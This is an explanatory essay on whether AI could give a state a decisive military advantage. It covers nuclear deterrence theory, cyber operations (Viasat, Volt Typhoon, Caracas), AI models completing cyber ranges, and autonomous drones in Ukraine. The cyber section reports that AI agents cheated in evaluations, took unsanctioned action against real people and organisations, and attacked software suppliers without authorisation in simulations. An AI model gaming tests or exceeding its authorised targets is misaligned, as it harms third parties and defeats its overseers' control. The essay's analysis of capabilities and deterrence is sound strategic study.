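# Decisive weapons and capabilities in an AI-era war, and whether disabling nuclear and AI arsenals would be enough

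## What would make a weapon or capability decisive?

A weapon or capability is decisive if it settles a war by itself, or nearly does. Artificial intelligence has revived the search for one. Some AI researchers and strategists expect that a state with a large enough lead in AI could find and destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons, disable their AI, and then dictate terms to everyone else. Others doubt that the weapons would work, or that other states would obey even if they did. The debate is mostly about the United States and China, which have both nuclear weapons and leading AI companies, and Russia, which has nuclear weapons but no leading AI company. A state's AI arsenal here includes its chips and data centres, the people who build its AI, the AI-equipped systems already in its forces, and its model weights, the files of numbers that hold its trained models, which a thief could copy.

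People use "decisive" for at least three different achievements: winning a campaign, forcing a state to yield, and preventing a later challenge. Arguments about AI and war often shift from one to another. In May and June 1940, the German army won its campaign against France in about six weeks and forced the French government to sign an armistice. But Germany had not prevented a later challenge, and Allied armies drove it out four years later. Winning a campaign may also fail to make a state yield. *The War of Disruption* (2026), a study from India's Takshashila Institution, concludes that American air superiority over Iran in a recent war did not bring the quick strategic result that Western planners had assumed.

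### Decisive strategic advantage

The most demanding of these achievements is preventing any rival from mounting a later challenge. In writing about AI, a lead large enough to do this is called a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a technological and general lead big enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. He expected such dominance to take the form of a "singleton", a lasting world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on the period, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy.

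Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, uses a narrower definition in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. An actor must have the "unilateral ability and plausible political will" to stop every rival from developing technology stronger than its own, while continuing its own development. Bostrom deliberately left willingness out of his definition, but Pimpale includes it because an option an actor would never take gives it no advantage. A pathogen that killed 99 per cent of humanity and spared a chosen few would not count for a democracy, which would never release it, though it might suit a terrorist group.

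A leader's willingness to attack can depend on the weapon. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, estimates that very accurate missiles with very small warheads could reduce the deaths from an attack on a nuclear arsenal from millions to tens of thousands. Such missiles might destroy no more silos than older ones that produce more fallout, so they would change little under Bostrom's definition. But they could be decisive under Pimpale's narrower definition, because a leader who would refuse to kill millions might order the less deadly attack.

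Pimpale's bar is lower than Bostrom's in another respect, because it requires stopping a rival from building better technology but not ruling it. A country frozen at its present level could keep its government, its laws and a population bent on resistance. Pimpale accepts this because he expects an actor that keeps improving while everyone else stands still to dominate eventually. That forecast may be right, but it depends on the freeze lasting until the actor dominates. His definition also covers arrangements without any fighting. For example, the leaders of a joint AI project run by a group of countries would hold the advantage if the treaty governing it severely punished defectors.

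### The vocabulary of deterrence

Among major powers, the main obstacle to any such advantage is nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) credit it with keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war, since each could expect that attacking the other would lead to its own destruction. They also show that deterrence has limits. The American arsenal did not keep Russia out of Ukraine, because Ukraine did not matter enough to Americans to make it believable that they would risk Russian retaliation by carrying out a nuclear threat.

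Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the condition in which each side could suffer the other's worst attack and still do unacceptable damage in return, which is called a *second strike*. The usual example of a second-strike weapon is a missile submarine, which can fire from hiding at sea after the bases at home have been destroyed. Owning nuclear weapons does not guarantee a second strike. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling compared the problem to two gunfighters in a Western town who can each kill the other, though only the slower one dies. A state that fears being the slower one may adopt *launch on warning*, firing when its sensors report an attack, before anything lands.

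Strategists sort attacks by their targets. A *counterforce strike* hits the enemy's weapons and forces, such as missile silos, bomber bases and submarine ports. If it leaves the victim unable to retaliate, it is a disarming first strike. A *countervalue strike* hits what the enemy would hate to lose, such as cities and industry. Hiroshima is the clearest example. Schelling thought that destroying the city brought little military gain and that the bomb's political target was the survivors in Tokyo. A *decapitation strike* hits leaders and their means of command. Goldstein and Salib give the example of the United States, where, as far as the public knows, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Assassinating the president might therefore delay retaliation until somebody established who was next in line.

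An attacker can strike forces and threaten cities in the same war. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, proposed that even in a nuclear war the principal targets should be the enemy's forces, not its population. Schelling noted that this was odd by the standards of earlier wars. The United States would hold in reserve a massive capacity to destroy cities, and the enemy would have a strong reason to bargain while its cities still stood.

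Pimpale breaks MAD into three conditions. The attacked country's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, enough of its weapons must survive to carry it out, and the damage must matter to the attacker. Decapitation strikes target the leaders, and counterforce strikes target the weapons. Missile defences and deep shelters reduce the damage, and a ruler who cares nothing for his own people's lives may not be deterred by it. A capability that leaves all three conditions in place does not free its owner from deterrence.

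*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws the same distinction. It uses "subnuclear dominance" for a superiority that lets a state subdue adversaries without upsetting the nuclear balance. One example is a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" also upsets the nuclear balance, and sensors that exposed every submarine might provide one. Sam Winter-Levy made the same point in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said that while nuclear deterrence lasts, even a very large lead in AI will not necessarily let one power dominate another, but it could if AI undermines deterrence.

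### Taking something and making someone give it

Schelling's distinction between brute force and coercion helps explain what a state could do with a rival it had disarmed. A state using brute force takes, holds or blocks something by overcoming the enemy's strength. A state using coercion influences the enemy's choices by threatening pain that the enemy can avoid by complying. Unlike brute force, which succeeds when a state uses it, a threat succeeds best when the state doesn't have to carry it out. Schelling attributed Denmark's submission in the Second World War to the violence that Germany held back, even though Denmark came through the war almost undamaged by European standards.

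Unlike force, coercion works only if the victim knows what the coercer wants and believes both that refusal will bring pain and that compliance will prevent it. A man who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to obey. But coercion can obtain things that require the victim's collaboration, which force alone cannot. Schelling gives the example of the hold that police use in an arrest. An officer can knock a man out with a blow, but to make him walk to jail, the officer uses a grip that hurts only when the man resists.

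A single goal in a conflict over AI can require both brute force and coercion. Bombing a rival's data centres is brute force, which works whether or not the rival agrees. Keeping the rival from rebuilding them for thirty years is harder, because the attacker must either find and bomb each new site throughout that time or use coercion to make the rival prefer not to build.

Schelling also noticed that nuclear weapons had changed the order of events in war. Armies once had to win before they could devastate the enemy's population, and the loser could not do the same to the winner's cities. With nuclear weapons, a state that has lost every battle can still devastate the victor. A successful disarming strike would give the attacker the advantage that victors once had, because it could hurt the victim without the victim being able to reply in kind. In Schelling's view, that gives the attacker,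 at best, an opportunity for unopposed violence, which it must still find a way to turn into something it wants.

Soldiers tend to dislike this way of thinking. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, reports that the word "coercion" suggests blackmail to them and that few officers regard killing and dying as a form of communication. This may be one reason why claims about new weapons so often cover only the campaign and not what happens after it.

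### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar that the other side spends. The idea comes from Cold War arguments about missile defence. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so every dollar of offence forces the defender to spend ten, and the defender loses the arms race. If the interceptor costs $100,000 instead, the defender spends only ten cents per dollar of offence, and building more interceptors makes sense. Pimpale thinks AI could upset deterrence by changing this ratio. By the mid-2030s, he argues, AI-assisted research could cut the leading state's cost of developing and making military hardware by an order of magnitude, while its rivals went on paying the old prices.

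His example assumes one interceptor for each missile. In general:

ratio = (interceptors needed per missile × price of an interceptor) ÷ price of a missile

If the defender has to fire four interceptors to be reasonably sure of a hit, the cheap interceptor's ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.4, which still favours the defender. If the missile releases eight warheads before any interceptor reaches it, and each warhead needs four interceptors, the defender spends $3.2 million against a $1 million missile, which favours the offence. This overstates the offence's gain, because a missile with eight warheads would cost more than one with a single warhead. The cost advantage therefore depends on accuracy and the stage of flight at which interception happens, as well as on price.

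Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* objects that an interceptor's price should be compared with the loss it prevents, not with the price of the missile it stops, and cites the night in October 2024 when Iran fired two hundred ballistic missiles at Israel. The objection is sound for a single night, when a defender will gladly spend more than the attacker to save a city. Over a decade of building, however, the ratio of the two sides' spending matters again, because a government that spends ten dollars for every one its rival spends will run short first unless it is much richer.

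### AI in service, AI in the laboratory, and superintelligence

Armed forces already use AI. Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) describes AI, autonomous systems and drones as reshaping combat, but cautions that innovation is not the same as advantage. The Irregular Warfare Center, citing an analysis by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, reports that China is putting AI into warship management, threat evaluation, and unmanned systems for surveillance and strike. Anyone can check claims about such systems against their record in war, but adoption alone doesn't prove that they are effective.

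The forecasts for the 2030s concern AI that speeds up weapons research. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* sets its scenario between 2032 and 2038. Pimpale, who wrote it, supposes that AI will by then do most programming and almost all low-expertise office work. This AI is "not necessarily superintelligent", but engineers could use it to design satellites, interceptors and guidance systems quickly and cheaply, and the weapons themselves rely on known technology. The scenario's weak point is its assumption that AI progress continues at roughly its recent pace. Pimpale grants that research would eventually stop getting faster, because people can run physical experiments only so quickly.

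The largest claims concern superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which nobody is known to have built. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state that alone had it might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay "Situational Awareness" (2024) circulated widely in Washington, expects superintelligent systems to locate an adversary's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib accept that he could be right but warn against assuming that no task would be too hard for such systems. They note that better sensors would not change the physics that limits how far a submarine's noise carries through churning water.

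Whether a capability is decisive depends largely on the size of its owner's lead. If an AI went from human level to far beyond it in hours or weeks, its owner might reach technologies that would otherwise be decades away, with no rival close behind. Judging by current methods, Pimpale thinks this would take months or years. Several projects could then advance at the same time with none far ahead, which would make a decisive advantage less likely.

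He also argues that the decisive capability will probably be something engineers can already describe. Known technologies are easier to reach, and a leader who fears being caught has reason to use the first one that works. As a precedent, he cites H. G. Wells, who wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. One prediction chosen in hindsight is weak evidence, since many imagined weapons were never built. But the incentive to use the first technology that works is real, and it gives some reason to examine the known candidates one by one.

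### Four tests

The same four questions apply to every candidate in the sections that follow. These questions are a working standard, not established doctrine, though each draws on the ideas above.

1. Does it remove the victim's ability to hurt back?
2. Can the attacker know beforehand that it will work?
3. How soon can the victim counter it?
4. Does it bring about the political result that the attacker wants?

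The more damage an attacker would tolerate, the less of its enemy's ability to retaliate it needs to remove. Pimpale notes that much depends on whether the attacker would tolerate losing a city or two, and suspects that authoritarian governments and states already at war would tolerate more. A defender can also retaliate without nuclear weapons. Jewish armed groups in Palestine could not expel the British in the late 1940s, but in Schelling's account they caused enough pain and fear through terrorism to eventually influence Britain's decision to leave.

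An attacker would struggle to know in advance whether a disarming attack would work, because nobody can rehearse one at full scale. If five things must all go right, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance, the whole attack works about 77 per cent of the time. For a 99 per cent chance overall, each part needs about 99.8 per cent. A real attack could tolerate some failures, since missile defence could intercept some of the weapons that the other parts missed. But the attacker has only estimates of these probabilities, and a mistake could lead to the destruction of its own cities.

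Some countermeasures take years to build, but others require only a change of orders. Goldstein and Salib mention that a government worried about decapitation could give more people the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. Both raise the risk of accidental war. Pimpale argues that the state with better AI would respond to each countermeasure faster than its rival could devise the next. But he estimates that turning a sufficient AI lead into a usable capability would take two to five years. A rival that saw this coming could use that time to build up its arsenal or sabotage the leader's AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call deterrence through such sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

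The political result is the least studied of the four. Strategists disagree about whether a superior nuclear arsenal helps a state compel others, and Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* that it does not. Secrecy makes compelling others harder. An attacker that hides a new capability gives its rivals no time to prepare a counter, but it cannot threaten anyone with a weapon they have never heard of, so it has to attack. If it displays the capability, rivals may give way without a war, or they may start building defences such as tunnels. An attacker that struck without first revealing its capability could still make threats afterwards with its remaining nuclear weapons. Pimpale assumes that the victim would then have to surrender, whereas on Schelling's account the bargaining would only be starting.

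## Could cyber operations paralyse a major power?

Cyber operations are the only candidate for a decisive weapon that AI models can already carry out largely by themselves, at least in tests. A cyber operation uses an enemy's own computers to steal information from it or to make something stop working. To paralyse a major power, an attacker would have to disable so many power stations, telephone networks, ports and military systems at once that the government could not fight or govern.

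The attacker has to get into the right systems and stay there unnoticed, perhaps for years, because it may not know when the war will come. The damage has to happen when the attacker's other forces need it, and it has to outlast the victim's repairs. Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion* compares this to older forms of subversion, in which agents also took control of something without alerting its owner. The victim still has a large advantage, because once it notices the intruder it can disconnect, wipe or replace the machine.

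### From Viasat to Volt Typhoon

In the best-documented wartime case, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network belonging to the American company Viasat, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), they sent commands that overwrote data in tens of thousands of modems, and large numbers of these dropped off the network within about 45 minutes. Most of the active modems in Ukraine went down. The network was stable again within days and a factory reset could restore a modem, but by the end of March the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

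Much of the lasting disruption fell outside Ukraine. About 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon kept turning but lost the link operators used to restart them after a fault. Nearly 2,000 were still disconnected a month later, according to *Az Ukrajnát célzó „Viasat-hack” hatása Európában* (2022), a report from Hungary's cyber security institute (NKI).

The effect on the Ukrainian army is less clear. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) quoted Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian official, on a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. Zhora later said in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that he had meant nearly the opposite, since the army had lost a backup service while its main communications kept working. He had an interest in making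 Ukraine sound resilient, and CFR's *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) does list a loss of military communications. A study from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls an effect on front-line units plausible but unconfirmed. It concludes that Russian cyber attacks may have helped the initial invasion modestly and have done negligible damage since. Ordinary radio jamming gave Russian troops a clearer advantage near Kyiv.

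Cutting off an army's communications can weaken it considerably, as happened to Russian forces in February 2026. They had been using thousands of smuggled terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, until Ukrainian officials got them switched off. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine recaptures 400 sq km of territory* quotes American military and intelligence officials describing Russian capabilities as "temporarily yet significantly degraded". Nobody had to hack Starlink, because SpaceX runs the network and helped restrict where terminals would work, as Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence Says Ukraine Regained Territory* explains. Russian limits on the messaging service Telegram added to the confusion at the same time, so the Starlink cut-off does not account for the whole effect.

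In February 2024 American security agencies announced that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis or war. China denied involvement. The intrusions are good evidence that attackers can keep hidden access to a major power's infrastructure for years. They are weaker evidence that attackers could use that access to paralyse the country, because the agencies described access rather than outages, and operators who know about an intruder can start removing it.

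### The blackout in Caracas

On 3 January 2026 American forces flew into Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, while parts of the city had no electricity. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had been "layering different effects" to open a path for the force. President Trump said the lights had gone out because of "a certain expertise" the United States had. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out how vague both remarks were. A Cyber Command spokesperson added only that the command was "proud to support" the operation, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026). None of the three said outright that a cyber attack had cut the power.

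Press reports went further. In *Cyberattack in Venezuela demonstrated precision of U.S. capabilities*, Barnes and Kurmanaev (2026) cite unnamed American officials who said that a cyber attack caused the blackout and also allowed the power to be restored. But Brumfield, in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, describes photographs and videos of serious physical damage to at least three substations. Both accounts could be true of different substations. According to Briefly's *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, several substations were working again within two hours, which is quick for equipment damaged by explosives.

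It is also hard to separate the effects of cyber operations from those of the rest of the raid. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’* reports that the force included about 150 aircraft, among them Navy electronic-warfare jets. CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe* attributes the failure of Venezuelan command to electronic warfare "and possibly cyber", and notes that the air defences were undisguised and in the open. Barnes and Kurmanaev themselves say Venezuela's military lacked sophisticated cyber defences. The raid is therefore poor evidence of what cyber operations could do to China, Russia or the United States.

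### Speed, intensity and control

Cyber operations have achieved less in war than people expected. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that this is because an attacker cannot have speed, intensity and control all at once. Speed is how quickly the attacker can get from a decision to an effect, intensity is how much harm the effect does, and control is how far the attacker can make the effect happen where, when and as it intended.

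The trade-off comes from the need for secrecy. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study an unfamiliar system, so it is more likely to make a mistake or be noticed. Doing more harm usually means reaching more systems, or better-guarded ones, which takes time and creates more chances of discovery. A very destructive attack is also harder to confine. The Viasat attack fits this pattern reasonably well. It was well timed and hit many modems at once, but the harm was reversible and spread to German wind farms that had no part in the war.

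Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that cyber operations tend to become less effective as a state's goals become more important and urgent. If he is right, they are least effective where a war plan would need them most. He was replying to Jason Healey, who objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”* (2022) that the verdict of "limited utility" ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer accepted that states can use cyber operations in many strategic settings, but held that the trade-off applies in all of them because every cyber operation depends on secret exploitation.

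His evidence came from Russia's operations against Ukraine, when skilled people did most of the work by hand. AI could change the trade-off a great deal if the main cause is a shortage of skilled labour, but it will help attackers less if the main cause is the victim's ability to notice and respond.

### What AI models have done on test ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures attacking skill on simulated networks called "cyber ranges". Its range *The Last Ones* has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, and that it completed an average of 22 steps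 over ten attempts. Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 averaged 16. A second range, *Cooling Tower*, simulates a site with industrial control equipment.

*Zero Energy*, whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026, is much harder. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. Its designers did not plant a route through, so the model has to find its own way to administrative control of the research network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

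| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
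| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts for *Zero Energy*. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though it had done better than any other model in an AISI comparison on *The Last Ones*, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports. The newer models therefore have some ability that the old range could not measure.

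AISI also tracks progress on shorter tasks, measuring each by how long a human expert would need to complete it. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing roughly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns that the recent estimates are very uncertain because only six tasks in the set take a human eight hours or more.

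OpenAI made a similar judgement about its own model on 3 September 2026, when it unveiled GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to rate dangerous capabilities. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, the rating means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. The rating is the company's own classification of a capability and does not show that anyone could disable a country with the model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular that used current software with no planted flaws, found a large but uneven improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges and from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones.

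None of the ranges had human defenders. The earlier ones lacked most defensive tools, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. *Zero Energy* did run automated protection on its machines, but neither humans nor AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features. A setup error let the models reach internal services without the hacking that should have been required. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore cautioned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

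The ranges test whether a model can take control of a network once it has some access. They do not test other abilities that a strategic attack could require, such as hiding there for a year, causing an outage at a chosen hour, or keeping the system down while engineers try to restore it. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI describing its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or a human guide might have taken the models further.

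### Does AI loosen the trade-off?

The evidence is strongest for speed. At $168 a run, trying a thousand networks like *Zero Energy* would cost about $168,000, less than many companies pay one security expert for a year. AI also helps with intensity, because an attacker can work on many targets at once instead of waiting for its few best people to be free. Canada's cyber agency describes attackers using AI tools to link several stages of an attack and repeat them against many targets, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026).

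AI may make cyber operations harder to control. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and in one of them AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It also found that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A government preparing a secret attack for a particular night would not want an agent that picks extra targets, since one careless intrusion could expose the others. So AI seems to give an attacker more speed and intensity for a given amount of control, but the attacker still has to trade these off against each other.

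Defenders can use the same models, and it is disputed whether this leaves attackers better or worse off. The argument that attackers gain is that many defenders cannot fix flaws quickly enough. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attacks exploited old weaknesses but were faster, more persistent and cheaper. The NCSC now tells organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, which many cannot do because their equipment is old or their systems have to run all the time. The tools are also spreading. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones in cyber skill by four to seven months. The NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

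Defenders have full access to their own networks and can look for flaws before anyone attacks. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to search a test copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Old weaknesses also have known fixes. But somebody has to install each fix, old or new, on every affected machine without breaking anything that depends on it. AI cannot yet replace a security team. In a benchmark described by SecurityBrief US, frontier models fell well short as stand-alone defenders, though the benchmark comes from a company that sells AI security products.

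The attacks of autumn 2026 suggest that attackers have gained the most so far, but not enough to cause paralysis. The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October and had restored most of the affected applications by 19 November, according to WPXI's *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026). Canada discovered a breach of its export-control system on 25 November and had the system running again three days later. Britain's welfare department lost some online services but kept paying benefits and pensions. The governments have not publicly identified the attackers, who may not have intended lasting damage, so a state in a major war could well do more damage.

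### Cyber operations and the four tests

Cyber operations do badly on the first test, whether an attack removes the victim's ability to retaliate. A blackout would not sink a missile submarine or ground a bomber, so it could give the attacker at most what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance. An attack on civilian infrastructure alone would give a nuclear-armed government a strong reason to retaliate and leave it able to do so. This reasoning does not cover attacks on the systems that carry launch orders or sabotage of a rival's AI projects.

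The attacker would also struggle to know beforehand that the attack would work. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent. If an attack had to succeed against ten such networks at once, and each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, all ten would succeed only about 8 per cent of the time.

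An attacker can do better by breaking in early and striking only once it has all the access it needs, as Volt Typhoon may have been trying to do. But it must then keep that access until it strikes. If defenders find 1 per cent of intrusions each month, about 70 per cent survive for three years, but the chance that ten independent intrusions all survive that long is only about 3 per cent. AI makes it easier to replace lost access, which is perhaps its most important contribution to such a plan. AI cannot confirm that the victim's grid will fail as predicted, because the attacker can't rehearse on the real one.

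How soon the victim recovers depends on what has broken. Some Caracas substations came back within hours and Viasat's network within days, but thousands of users needed new modems and some wind turbines were not reconnected for more than a month. Simultaneous attacks on many industries would slow recovery, since those industries would compete for the same engineers and spare parts. Outside help speeds recovery. American and European specialists assisted Ukraine's defenders before and during the invasion, although Chatham House notes that nobody without inside knowledge can measure how much difference this made.

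The weakest part of the case is the claim that a cyber attack would achieve a political result. Ukraine kept fighting after the Viasat attack. Threatening a cyber attack is also difficult, because a threat specific enough to be believed may tell the victim which systems to check. A state could use its hidden access without warning, but it would then have to offer to stop the damage in exchange for concessions, and the victim might expect to repair the damage anyway. The Caracas raid achieved its political result because soldiers landed and took Maduro away. Cyber operations may have helped them by causing a few hours of darkness and confusion, which is useful in a war when other forces are ready to exploit it.

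## Could large numbers of autonomous weapons win a war?

The American defence department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human help. Few of the millions of drones in Ukraine meet that definition, but they are still the best evidence of what weapons with more autonomy could do, because both armies depend on drones and keep adding AI to them. So far drones have made it very hard for either army to advance but have not made either government give up.

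### How much the machine does

Pilots steer most drones at the front by remote control. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot watches video from its camera and flies it into the target. The pilot needs a working link to the drone for the whole flight. Short-range FPV drones use radio links with a range of roughly 15 km, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026), and jamming can break the link just before impact.

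AI guidance in the last stretch of flight deals with this problem. After the pilot picks a target, a small computer on the drone tracks it and steers towards it even if the link fails. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) describes a module that does this for $50 to $100.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the hit rate at 10 to 20 per cent without such guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it. With guidance, a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers rather than a controlled trial, and better units may have received the modules first. A large improvement is still plausible, because guidance prevents many of the misses caused by jamming and unskilled piloting.

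Some drones now choose their own targets. Teslova (2026) reports in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* that Ukraine launches the American-designed Hornet towards an area that may be more than 100 miles away, where its AI looks for military vehicles. An analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, an American organisation that maps the fighting, says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) that the Hornet can "independently select its target". RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, calls drones of this class semi-autonomous. Both descriptions can be accurate if a person chooses the area and the drone then selects a vehicle within it.

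This happened sooner than some people in the industry expected. In October 2025 the Ukrainian drone maker Yaroslav Azhnyuk said that mass deployment of full autonomy was "nowhere in sight", according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). He may still be right about full autonomy, but within eight months Ukraine was regularly using the Hornet against Russian supply lines.

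Swarms, in which drones coordinate with each other, are further behind. Ukrainian forces have flown over a hundred missions with software that lets a group of drones decide which one strikes first. But Euromaidan Press reports that developers have found swarms far harder to build than they expected.

| Degree of autonomy | What a person still does | Use in Ukraine by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Steers the drone into the target | Standard |
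| AI guidance in the last stretch | Picks the target | Large scale on FPV drones since 2025 and on mid-range drones since 2026 |
| Target selection by machine | Picks the area to search | Some mid-range drones |
| Coordinated swarm | Gives a group of drones its task | Small numbers of missions |

The dates for AI guidance come from Trench Art, a newsletter about the war. People may still control the machines in an attack without infantry. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry. In a similar attack near Kharkiv in December 2024, people controlled the robots remotely.

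### Millions of drones and a front that barely moves

Ukraine made about 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn (2026), in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, expected it to make 5 to 6 million in 2026, while TechRadar reported that Ukraine planned to make 10 million. Ukraine's then commander-in-chief said Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026 (Kyiv Post, 2026).

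Horowitz and colleagues attribute 75 to 85 per cent of casualties in the front-line "kill zone" to drones. The kill zone is the strip of land where drones can find and hit almost anything that moves. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) claims that FPV drones alone cause 60 per cent of Russian losses.

Very little land changes hands. Russia gained just under 20 square kilometres in November 2026 and has averaged about 10.5 a month since May, according to Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*. In 2024 and 2025 it was taking hundreds of square kilometres a month. The Ukrainian general staff counted 68,104 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in November, according to Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026). That is about 3,400 for each square kilometre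 of net gain. Ukraine has an interest in a high count, but even half that number would be very high for so little land.

Ukraine has not broken through either. *Starlink helped Ukraine pull off Operation Vivaldi* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukraine retook 277 square kilometres north of Lyman in the operation. That is about a quarter of one per cent of the Ukrainian territory that Russia holds.

### Why attackers cannot get through

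Drones help defenders more than attackers because defenders can hide in a cellar for days, while attackers and the trucks that supply them have to move in the open. Attackers used to reduce this danger by massing enough tanks and guns to overwhelm the defence, but massing now gives drones more targets. Russia therefore sends small groups to slip between Ukrainian positions, though these groups struggle to hold the ground they reach.

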